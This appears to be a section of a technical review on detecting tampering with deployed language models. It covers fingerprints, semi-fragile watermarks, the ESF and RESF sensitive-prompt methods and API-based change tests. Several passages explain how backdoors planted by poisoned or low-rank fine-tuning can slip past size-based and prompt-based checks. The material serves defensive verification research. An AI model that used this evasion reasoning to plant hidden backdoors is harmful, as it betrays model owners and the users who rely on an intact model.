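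Some ownership fingerprints are much less durable. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter completely erased an older trained-in fingerprint called Chain&Hash. *CTCC* (2025) reports that trained-in fingerprints stayed stable under 4-bit quantization, while ProFLingo, which optimizes prompts for an unmodified model, became less reliable. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes another prompt-based method, TRAP, as a test of exact identity that misses fine-tuned and quantized versions. TRAP still would not be a dependable integrity check, because in experiments by Hu and colleagues it matched 79% of the quantized variants of one model and 59% of unrelated quantized models.

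### What each check leaves unanswered

A robust fingerprint that still matches after fine-tuning does not show whether the fine-tuning was harmful. If 77% of an owner's secret answers survive, the host may have trained the model to follow instructions better, or may have added a backdoor. Most of the variants that Hu and colleagues failed to identify had lost a lot of general ability. For the base model Mistral-7B, the missed variants scored about 20 percentage points lower on MMLU. A careful attacker keeps the model's ordinary abilities intact, so would probably leave the fingerprint intact too.

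A checker who compared all 300 word preferences, instead of checking whether enough of them matched, would still notice many modified models. But the public variants in those tests had often had substantial further training, and a narrow backdoor might change far fewer preferences.

A copier can break a fragile fingerprint with a little fine-tuning, so a mismatch doesn't rule out copying. A match is good evidence that a model is an unmodified copy, but it doesn't show who made the original. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with API access can derive a fingerprint from a model's existing behaviour and falsely claim to own the model. A secret that the owner trained into the model before release is harder to imitate.

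An owner can use both kinds of mark. If the robust fingerprint matches and the fragile one doesn't, the host is probably running a modified version of the owner's model. If neither matches, the host has probably replaced it. The owner has to embed the robust fingerprint before preparing the integrity check, because the training that embeds it changes the weights. Chen and colleagues generate a small adapter from a written description of each customer's fingerprint, so every customer's copy would need its own file hash and reference answers.

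### Marks that tolerate approved changes

A semi-fragile mark is meant to survive routine changes and break under malicious ones. *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting malicious tampering with up to 100% accuracy, while tolerating fine-tuning, pruning and quantization with an accuracy above 75%. If the 75% refers to the share of routine changes that pass, up to a quarter would still raise an alarm. In *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), the same researchers look for test images whose labels stay as expected after normal processing but become unstable after tampering.

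The same operation can be routine or malicious. Yuan and colleagues count fine-tuning as accidental, but attackers often install backdoors by fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues say a fragile watermark should reveal compression as well as backdoors and poisoning, because compression can put users at risk. A customer who paid for the full model would want to detect quantization, but an owner who had agreed to it would not.

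Nor can an owner define "approved" by the size of the weight change. Consider one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, here between −0.06 and 0.06, with a typical error of 0.0023. An attacker instead adds a low-rank adapter of the simplest kind, which responds to a single direction in the layer's input $a$. The norm in the table is the Frobenius norm of the whole change:

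| Change to the layer | Norm of the change | Typical shift on a random input | Shift on the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 9.5 | $0.15\,\lVert a\rVert$ | $0.15\,\lVert a\rVert$ |
| Low-rank backdoor | 1 | $0.016\,\lVert a\rVert$ | $1.0\,\lVert a\rVert$ |

The backdoor is about a tenth the size of the rounding error and shifts the output on a random input about a tenth as much, but on its trigger it shifts the output almost seven times as much. Any size limit loose enough to allow the quantization would also allow the backdoor. The example assumes that rounding errors behave like random noise and that the trigger lines up perfectly with the adapter, which real triggers won't quite do. Still, the example shows how a low-rank backdoor can be harder to detect than 4-bit quantization.

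A semi-fragile mark could do better by responding to the direction of a change as well as its size. Its designer could select inputs whose labels stay the same under several approved quantizations but change under a range of simulated backdoors. The result would depend on the quantizations and backdoors used to select the inputs, and an attacker could look for a backdoor unlike any of those simulated.

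When the owner knows the approved changes in advance, it can avoid the problem by approving specific versions of the model instead of kinds of change. The owner quantizes the model, evaluates the result and makes a separate fragile fingerprint for it. The host has to say which version it is running, and anything else counts as tampering. This is impractical if the host uses its own compression method and won't share the details, because the owner then has no reference copy to test.

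## Can sensitive prompts be built for a language model whose weights are known?

An owner who uploads a language model to a cloud host is in much the same position as the owner of an image classifier in 2018. Both have a reference copy to study and a deployed copy that only answers queries. The first output token can serve as the class label, as in the word-preference fingerprint. Two overlapping groups have built fragile fingerprints this way, in *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Bai also led the work on many-way ties and steep boundaries, while this Hu is a different person from the Hu behind the word-preference fingerprint. Both groups faced three obstacles.

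One problem is that language models usually sample their answers. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.67, an unchanged model gives a different token a third of the time. A checker who sent five such prompts and treated any other token as tampering would raise a false alarm about 86% of the time. Inputs near a tie worked best for image classifiers, but with sampling they make false alarms even more likely. With five exact two-way ties, the rate would be 97%.

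Prompts also consist of discrete tokens, which a search can't adjust slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient search can move smoothly through the space of embeddings. But almost every point in that space matches no token, so it can't be sent through a text API. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives about $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

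The last obstacle is the size of language models. The original search for sensitive samples computes a separate gradient for every class, and it took about three minutes per image on a vision model with 306.5 million weights. A language model may have 8 billion weights and more than 100,000 classes. A larger model's weights can also change in more directions without affecting its answers to a handful of prompts.

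### ESF: sensitivity as the length of a vector

Bai and colleagues reduce the cost by considering only the last layer, whose gradients are easy to write down. Let $a$ be the list of numbers entering that layer. The logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}a_j+b_i$$

The gradient of $z_i$ with respect to its own row of weights is $a$, and its gradient with respect to every other row is zero. Adding up the squared gradients over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives

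$$S=V\,\|a\|^2$$

Since $V$ is fixed, the owner only has to find a prompt that gives $a$ a large norm. The search needs only first derivatives and does not require gradients with respect to the weights.

This shortcut takes much less computation but makes the prompts slightly less sensitive. On Llama-3-8B, finding one prompt took 299 seconds and 66 GB of memory, compared with 1,017 seconds and 105 GB for a search that used the gradients of all layers. In tests with a backdoor trained into the last three layers, a single prompt from the slower search detected the change more often in all five models, by 2 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and up to 15 on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Five prompts from either search detected at least 99.6% of these changes.

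Bai and colleagues also argue that raising the last layer's sensitivity raises that of the whole network. Their measurements on Qwen-2.5-0.5B support this better than their mathematical proof does. When they raised the last layer's sensitivity over 1,000 steps, the sensitivity of the other layers followed the same trend. The proof limits the ratio between two layers' sensitivities to a range that widens with every layer in between. If each of 30 layers could amplify a signal by 1 to 2 times, the top of the range would be about a billion times the bottom, so one layer's sensitivity could double while another's fell.

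A long $a$ does not by itself make the ranking of tokens fragile. If $a$ doubles in length, a given change to the last layer's weights shifts the logits twice as far, but the gaps between the logits also double, apart from the effect of the offsets $b_i$. The smallest weight change that can reorder the top two tokens, $m/(\sqrt2\,\|a\|)$, therefore stays the same. The older sensitivity measure favoured inputs near a tie because it included softmax, which ESF's measure leaves out. The search also changes the direction of $a$, and may find unusual directions in which the ranking is less stable. Bai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

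They offer a proof that a more sensitive prompt guarantees a larger expected shift in the probabilities of the top tokens, but one step assumes that the logits move by at least the gradient norm times the size of the weight change. To first order, that product is the most the logits can move, and a particular attack may not move them at all, as with the input $(10,-10)$ in the linear example.

### Fifty admissible tokens

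To allow for sampling, Bai and colleagues record the 50 most probable first tokens under the reference model. The checker sends the prompt once, splits the returned text into tokens and reports tampering if the first token isn't among the 50. Many hosts sample from no more than the top 50 tokens, so an unchanged model on these hosts never triggers a false alarm. False alarms can occur if the host samples from more tokens.

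The check loses some sensitivity in return, because a modified model passes whenever it samples one of the 50 recorded tokens, even if their order has changed completely. If the tampering moves a share $u$ of the probability to tokens outside the set, one query detects it with probability $u$. A classifier check can detect tampering when the top two classes swap places, but here a token ranked 51st or lower has to become a likely answer. Even so, one prompt detected 8-bit quantization in 43% to 66% of tests, so answers to the optimized prompts must be very unstable.

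Checking more output tokens raises the detection rate. For the backdoor in the last three layers, checking the first three tokens instead of only the first raised the single-prompt detection rate from 47.6% to 62.4% on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and from 65.0% to 80.6% on Mistral-7B. A later token is slightly less informative on its own because it depends on the tokens sampled before it, so the set of normal answers is larger.

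### Prompts that cover for one another

The owner generates 2,500 candidate prompts from random starting texts and keeps the 500 most sensitive. To assemble a set for one check, the owner picks one of these at random, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose $a$ is farthest from the nearest $a$ already in the set. Bai and colleagues call this the Max Coverage Strategy.

For the last layer, the distance between two prompts' $a$ vectors is informative because $a$ is also the gradient of each logit. All the chosen vectors are long, so two that are far apart usually point in different directions and complement each other, as the inputs $(10,-10)$ and $(10,10)$ did. If customers need sets of different sizes, a trusted third party can store the 124,750 pairwise distances between the 500 prompts and assemble each set on request.

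Choosing prompts that were far apart made a large difference in tests with the backdoored Qwen-2.5-0.5B. One prompt detected the change in 47.6% of tests, two random prompts in 61.6%, and two prompts chosen to be far apart in 88.2%. If the two random prompts had failed independently, they would have detected the change in about 73% of tests. They may have fallen short of this because some of the modified copies were harder to detect than others.

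The paper does not explain how ESF turns the result of its search back into tokens. The search adds small steps to the input, which is possible only with embeddings, but the finished prompts presumably consisted of tokens, because Bai and colleagues measure how predictable they are as text. Rounding an embedding to the nearest token can destroy much of the sensitivity, so anyone reproducing the method has to work out this conversion first.

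### RESF: steep entropy

Hu and colleagues start from statistics rather than from the size of the logits' response. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the reference model gives token $y$ first, and $p'_y$ the probability after tampering. They look for prompts with a large Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are:

$$D=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{p'_y}$$

The owner doesn't know $p'$. For a small weight change $\Delta$, however, $D$ is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^{\!\top}F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which the owner can compute from the reference model. If the change is random, the average divergence is proportional to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, called its trace:

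$$\mathrm{tr}\,F=\sum_y p_y\,\|\nabla_\theta\log p_y\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The trace plays the same role as $S$ did for classifiers, and it too needs a gradient for every token. Hu and colleagues replace it with a single gradient, that of the entropy $H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y$. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same token, and $\log V$ if all tokens are equally likely. They show that

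$$\mathrm{tr}\,F\ge\frac{\|\nabla_\theta H\|^2}{(\log V)^2}$$

A prompt whose entropy responds strongly to the weights must therefore have a large trace, although a prompt can have a large trace without a steep entropy. The full objective also penalizes entropy itself, with a weight $\lambda$, so that the unchanged model's answers stay predictable:

$$\max_x\;\|\nabla_\theta H\|-\lambda H$$

A case with only two possible tokens shows which prompts this favours. Let $p$ be the first token's probability and $m$ its lead over the second in logits. At temperature 1,

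$$\mathrm{tr}\,F=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|^2,\qquad \|\nabla H\|=p(1-p)\,|m|\,\|\nabla m\|$$

For a given $\|\nabla m\|$, the trace is largest at an exact tie. The entropy gradient is zero there because entropy is at its peak. The gradient is largest when the leading token has a probability of about 82%, where the trace is 58% of its value at a tie. The entropy penalty favours even more confident answers. RESF thus avoids exact ties, which makes its prompts less sensitive to small changes but leads to fewer unexpected outputs from an unchanged model.

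In their theory of change detection, Chauvin and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio for the best possible test on sampled tokens. Averaged over random changes to the last layer's weights, its square is proportional to

$$\frac{\|a\|^2}{T^2}\Bigl(1-\sum_y p_y^2\Bigr)$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that two samples from the model differ. ESF raises $\|a\|$ but does not control this chance, while RESF's entropy penalty tends to lower it. The formula describes an optimal test that uses many samples to detect a very small change, so it doesn't predict how well a simple rule will work with few samples. In the experiments, the penalty helped. With one prompt on Qwen2.5-0.5B, RESF detected a backdoor trained into all the weights in 89.4% of tests. Prompts optimized only for a steep entropy detected it in 64.3%, and prompts optimized only for low entropy in 42.9%.

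### Turning the result into tokens

RESF starts with 20 random tokens and freely adjusts their embeddings over 500 steps of gradient ascent. It then uses 200 steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to convert the result into real tokens. This algorithm uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and keeps those that best preserve the objective. The finished prompt looks like gibberish, but it can be sent to the API as ordinary text.

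RESF can also use several output tokens. Because the model strongly favours one first token, the owner can assume the model will produce it, add it to the prompt and optimize the response at the next position. With three positions, one prompt detected a LoRA backdoor in 68.9% of tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, up from 42.3% with one position. Each extra position requires another full round of optimization.

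### An error in the false alarm bound

Hu and colleagues justify the entropy penalty with a theoretical limit on how often an unchanged model gives a token other than its favourite. According to their Proposition 5.1,

$$\Pr[\text{not the top token}]\le\frac{H}{\log V}$$

This is false. When two tokens tie, the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The logarithm of Llama 3's vocabulary size is 11.76, so the proposition limits the probability to 0.059, but the true probability is 0.5. The proof assumes that the worst case spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. But for a given top probability, an even spread has the highest entropy, and a model that concentrates the rest on a few tokens has much less.

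A correct bound is easy to derive. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_y$, and the top token has the smallest value of $-\log p_y$. The entropy is therefore at least $-\log p_{\text{top}}$, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{not the top token}]\le 1-e^{-H}$$

For the two-way tie, this gives exactly 0.5. When the entropy $H$ is small, the bound is roughly $H$, almost 12 times the published one. An owner who wants to be sure that other tokens appear at most 5% of the time needs an entropy of 0.051 or less, whereas 0.59 would be enough under the published bound.

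The error doesn't affect the false alarm rates that Hu and colleagues measured, because they ran the check on unchanged models, and the check doesn't raise an alarm just because a token other than the most likely one appears.

They also claim that any sufficiently large change to the weights lowers the top token's probability by at least a certain amount. Their proof has the same problem with direction as ESF's. The probability drops by that amount if the change points directly against its gradient, but a change in another direction could leave the probability the same or raise it.

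### Two tests on the same answers

The checker sends each RESF prompt up to 100 times and must decide whether the pattern of first tokens could have come from the reference model. The host's temperature setting can also alter this pattern, even when the weights are unchanged. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted the responses of 41 models slightly more, on average, than switching to another model of the same family. RESF therefore uses two tests, one of which checks whether a change of temperature could explain the answers before it reports tampering.

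Before deployment, the owner runs the reference model at a fairly high temperature, 0.7 in the experiments, and records every first token with a probability above 1%. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ be the total probability of all other tokens. The first test, Rule E, raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears within the first $N_E$ queries, where

$$N_E=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-p_{\text{out}})}\right\rceil$$

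The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the test's intended false alarm rate, set at 1%. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.001, then $N_E$ is 11. An unchanged model would produce an outside token within 11 queries about 1.1% of the time, slightly more than intended because of the rounding. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.0001, then $N_E$ is 101, so an outside token in any of the 100 queries raises the alarm.

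Rule P compares the proportions. Lowering the temperature raises every probability to the same power $\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i(\beta)=\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

Halving the temperature corresponds to $\beta=2$, which changes recorded probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. After the 30th query and each later one, the checker finds the $\beta$ that best fits the answers so far. It then measures the remaining mismatch with Pearson's statistic, which takes the squared difference between the observed and expected counts for each token, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results.

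Suppose the three tokens appear 30, 60 and 10 times in 100 queries. No temperature can reverse the order of the first two. The best fit with $\beta\ge1$ is $\beta=1$, which predicts 60, 30 and 10, and the statistic is

$$\frac{30^2}{60}+\frac{30^2}{30}+0=45$$

The threshold is about 14.5, so the check reports tampering. It is this high because the test can run 71 times, once after each query from the 30th to the 100th, and Hu and colleagues divide the permitted false alarm rate of 5% among those runs.

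With one prompt, the combined check wrongly flagged unchanged models in 0.24% to 1.52% of tests, depending on the model. This rate can rise if the temperature is higher than the recorded one.

### Detection rates

Both groups tested almost the same five open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3 and one of Mistral. They fine-tuned copies for one pass through 5,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction set. They poisoned 500 of the examples to plant a backdoor. The table shows detection rates in per cent, giving the range across the five models for one prompt and the lowest rate on any model for five prompts.

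| Change | ESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 72.0–100 | 75.3–87.7 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 45.6–95.2 | 50.4–73.4 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56.2–80.0 | 32.0–64.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76.4–100 | 75.8–89.4 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 47.6–95.8 | 58.6–73.8 | 99.6 | 99.99 |
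| Backdoor, LoRA | 62.8–86.6 | 34.9–55.0 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| 4-bit quantization | 55.6–81.2 | 62.1–86.4 | 99.6 | 99.99 |
| 8-bit quantization | 43.4–66.2 | 37.9–82.3 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| Replacement by another of the five | 66.6–100 | 64.3–93.3 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

A single prompt does not reliably detect most changes, and the results vary greatly between models. ESF detected fine-tuning of the last three layers in 95.2% of tests on Llama-3-8B but only 45.6% on Qwen-2.5-0.5B. For both ESF and RESF, the replacement of one model with another was hardest to detect when both models were versions of Qwen. Low-rank adapters were especially hard to detect with RESF.

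The table doesn't show which method is better. ESF has the higher single-prompt rates for low-rank adapters, even though it takes one sample per prompt while RESF takes up to 100. RESF may have lost sensitivity because of its low-entropy requirement, or when the search converted its prompts into tokens. Hu and colleagues don't report their fine-tuning learning rate, so the modified copies may also have differed. They did not include ESF in their comparison.

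These rates are also weak evidence about unusual attacks. Bai and colleagues made ten copies for each kind of tampering, all by the same method. The 500 poisoned examples are a fairly heavy intervention, and neither group tested a direct edit to a few chosen weights.

The closest Hu and colleagues came to testing a very small change was stopping the poisoned training after ten steps, which they describe as minimal LoRA fine-tuning. One prompt detected the change in 37.65% of tests, and five prompts in 98.80%. The single-prompt rate is surprisingly close to the 42.25% reached after a full pass through the data. Perhaps the first few steps cause most of the shift that these prompts can detect. Or attaching the adapter may slightly change the model's arithmetic even before training. Testing a copy with an untrained adapter would separate the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues report no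 such test.

### Why are five prompts so much better than one?

RESF's results with five prompts are better than the single-prompt results would lead one to expect. If five prompts each have an independent 37.65% chance of detecting a change, at least one of them will do so with probability

$$1-(1-0.3765)^5\approx0.91$$

The reported rate is 98.80%. There is a similar gap for Mistral, where one prompt detected LoRA fine-tuning in 32.0% of tests. Five independent prompts would detect it in 85.5% of tests, but the reported rate with five is 97.8%.

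ESF also does better than the independence formula predicts, but its five prompts are chosen to complement one another. Hu and colleagues say they picked theirs at random. Random picks should do no better than the formula, apart from a slight gain from never picking the same prompt twice, and should do worse if some modified copies are harder to detect than others.

The false alarm rates are also hard to explain. If an alarm on any of the five prompts counted, the false alarm rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B would rise from 1.52% to about 7.4%, but Hu and colleagues report that it fell to 0.54%. Requiring alarms on a majority of the prompts would reduce false alarms but cut the detection rate in the ten-step test to about 28%. Combining all the answers in a single statistical test could improve both rates. The paper and its appendices give no rule for combining prompts and no reason for the 98.80%, so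 the single-prompt figures are the safer guide to RESF's sensitivity.

### Comparison with the image methods

Hu and colleagues also adapted two older methods, the original sensitive samples and PublicCheck, by treating the most likely token as the label. They tested each with one prompt on backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. "Ordinary prompts" are prompts that nobody had optimized, judged by RESF's two tests. The figures are detection rates in per cent.

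| Part of the model retrained | Ordinary prompts | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | RESF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 23.7 | 15.4 | 11.1 | 89.4 |
| Last three layers | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 62.1 |
| LoRA | 14.2 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 42.3 |

Optimizing the prompts roughly tripled or quadrupled the detection rate with the same tests, which is good evidence that the search works. The comparison with the older methods is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues attribute those methods' poor results to sampling, which often changes the top token and makes an intact model look modified. But such false alarms should make a check flag more modified models too, so they can't explain detection rates of 11% to 15%. Hu and colleagues give few details of how they adapted the image searches to text, and a poor adaptation could partly explain the low rates.

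### What the owner has to spend

Finding the prompts takes much more computation than sending them. On two Nvidia H20 graphics cards, ESF needed about 24 seconds per prompt for the smallest model and 299 seconds for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, producing all 2,500 candidates for Llama-3-8B one at a time would take almost nine days, although an owner could use a smaller pool.

RESF took about 8 hours to make 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model on the same hardware, or 288 seconds each. ESF needed between 103 and 147 seconds per prompt for models of that size. Hu and colleagues' objective still requires some computationally demanding second-order operations because it contains a gradient with respect to the weights, although they write in their introduction that it eliminates them. They acknowledge this requirement among the method's limitations, and add that it forces them to optimize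 one prompt at a time.

Running the check takes five queries with five ESF prompts, or up to 500 with five RESF prompts. Each query needs as little as one token of output.

Both groups tested their prompts on open models. They made the modified copies themselves, knew the sampling settings and had the exact reference weights. Neither group tried its prompts on a commercial service, where the host chooses the hardware and serving software. Customers of a closed model can't use either method on their own, because finding the prompts requires the weights.

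## Can a change be detected through a commercial API without the weights?

A customer who has no copy of a model can still check for changes by comparing a batch of the service's current answers with a batch of its earlier ones, or with answers from another provider the customer trusts. If the weights are public, the customer can also run a copy and compare against that. The number of queries needed depends on how much information the host returns with each answer and how well the customer chooses the prompts.

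### Two batches of text

Every API returns text, so a test that needs only text can run on all of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one from a two-sample test, the standard statistical tool for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. (This Gao is a different person from the Gaos of the watermarking papers.)

They measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions $k(y,y')$ at which both have the same token. If $P$ is the reference model and $Q$ the deployed one, the distance between them is

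$$D=\mathbb E[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb E[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb E[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

If two answers from the same model agree at 10 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from $P$ and one from $Q$ agree at only 8, then $D$ is 4. For identical models $D$ is zero on average, but the value computed from finite batches varies slightly. The customer therefore shuffles the answers between the two batches many times and recomputes $D$ after each shuffle. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the customer flags a change, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

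Counting matches position by position loses information about which tokens occur together. $D$ equals the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference in how often the two models put that token there. A model that writes "red car" and "blue bike" equally often therefore has a distance of zero from one that writes "red bike" and "blue car" equally often. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because long answers rarely repeat, so tests that compare whole answers need far more samples.

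In their simulations, five open models each continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text ten times, generating up to 50 tokens each time. The test detected quantized and watermarked versions at a median rate of 77.4%. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were prose.

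In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) from nine companies. The companies advertised each endpoint as one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI.

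Other researchers have had less success with this test. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantized copies of smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is what chance would produce at a 5% false alarm rate. They also measured large distances between instances of the same model at a reputable provider. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five unchanged models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and retrieved text, and it flagged 29 of the 30 cases. A new system prompt changes the distribution of answers, so the test correctly flags a difference, but a customer learns little from such an alarm about whether the weights have changed.

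### One token with its log probabilities

Detecting a small change in a model's probabilities from sampled text takes many samples. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 0.665 to 0.65. A customer who counts how often the token appears needs about 8,000 samples from each version before the drop is twice its standard error. If the host returns log probabilities, a few answers may be enough.

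Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this about as simply as possible. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate between identical requests even when the model stays the same, so the customer repeats the request in each period and averages. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$'s average log probability in the two periods, and $n$ for the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

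$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

If a token is missing from one answer's list, the customer fills in the lowest log probability on that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.09 to 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. The log probabilities shift by about 0.02, 0.06 and 0, so $S$ is about 0.03. To judge whether that is large compared with the usual fluctuation, the customer again shuffles the answers between the two periods, and reports a change if few of the shuffles give an $S$ as large as the observed value.

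To measure how small a change such methods can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, in steps that double in size:

- Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, each with 1 to 512 training steps on one example at a time.
- Pruning of between 1/1,024 and all of the weights, either the smallest ones or a random selection.
- Random noise on every weight, with a standard deviation between $2^{-15}$ and 1.

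They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and scored each method by the area under its ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every alarm threshold. The area is the probability that a comparison involving a changed model gets a higher score than one involving an unchanged model. It is 0.5 for a method that guesses and 1 for a method that always separates the two.

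| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A test in the benchmark used ten answers per prompt from each version, so collecting a new batch every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking and nearly $1,500 for Model Equality Testing.

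Log probability tracking detected much smaller changes than the other methods. It reached an area of 0.9 when pruning removed one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. It also detected a single step of full fine-tuning. The overall area for the algebra questions is almost as high, partly because it includes changes that any method can detect, such as the removal of all the weights.

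Low-rank adapters were hard for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights of one model about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. They attribute this to the limited ways an adapter can change the weights, but the learning rate probably matters too. They used $10^{-6}$ for both kinds of training, while people commonly train adapters at around $10^{-4}$. Adapters in real use may therefore be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

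The researchers also sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this monitoring would have missed most of the subtle changes that the same statistic detects in the benchmark. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

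The main obstacle is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned them. A host that still returns log probabilities can also make the check more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

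### Ties at low temperature

When the host returns only text, a customer can still make a single sampled token informative by choosing the right prompt and temperature. Chauvin and colleagues use border inputs, prompts on which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most likely next token. If two tokens tie and a change to the model raises the first one's logit by $\delta$ relative to the second's, the first token's probability becomes

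$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

For a shift of 0.01, this probability is 0.5025 at the usual temperature of 1, which is practically indistinguishable from a tie. It rises to 0.73 at temperature 0.01 and 0.99995 at 0.001, where one of the two answers almost never appears.

The signal-to-noise ratio from their theory makes this precise. Consider a change to the weights in one particular direction. Let $u_y$ be the rate at which token $y$'s logit moves as the change grows, and $\bar u$ the average of these rates, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The squared ratio is then

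$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_y p_y\,(u_y-\bar u)^2$$

Only differences between the rates count, because raising all logits together leaves the probabilities the same. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ and $n$ samples, the best possible test with a 5% false alarm rate misses the change with a probability of about

$$\Phi\bigl(1.645-\varepsilon\sqrt n\;\mathrm{SNR}\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. To miss only 5% of changes, the product $\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\mathrm{SNR}$ has to reach 3.29. For two tied tokens and a shift of 0.01, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{SNR}$ is $0.005/T$. The test therefore needs about 433,000 samples at temperature 1 but only about 43 at temperature 0.01.

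Lowering the temperature doesn't help on an ordinary prompt. With two leading tokens, the squared ratio is $p(1-p)/T^2$ times the squared difference between their rates. The table shows this first factor for an exact tie and for a prompt on which one token leads by 0.1:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | practically 0 |

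Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As the temperature falls to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost every direction of change if two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. If a single token leads, the ratio falls to zero, because the other tokens' probabilities shrink exponentially, which outweighs the growth of $1/T^2$. For a lead of 0.1, the factor is largest at a temperature of about 0.04, so a customer who could set the temperature freely might also be able to use near-ties.

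The exceptions to "almost every direction" are changes that move all the tied logits at the same rate. A random change has zero probability of doing this exactly. But tampering isn't random, and a backdoor that responds only to its trigger may hardly move the logits on an unrelated prompt. The theorem is about the limit of zero temperature and does not establish how large a shift must be for a real check to detect it.

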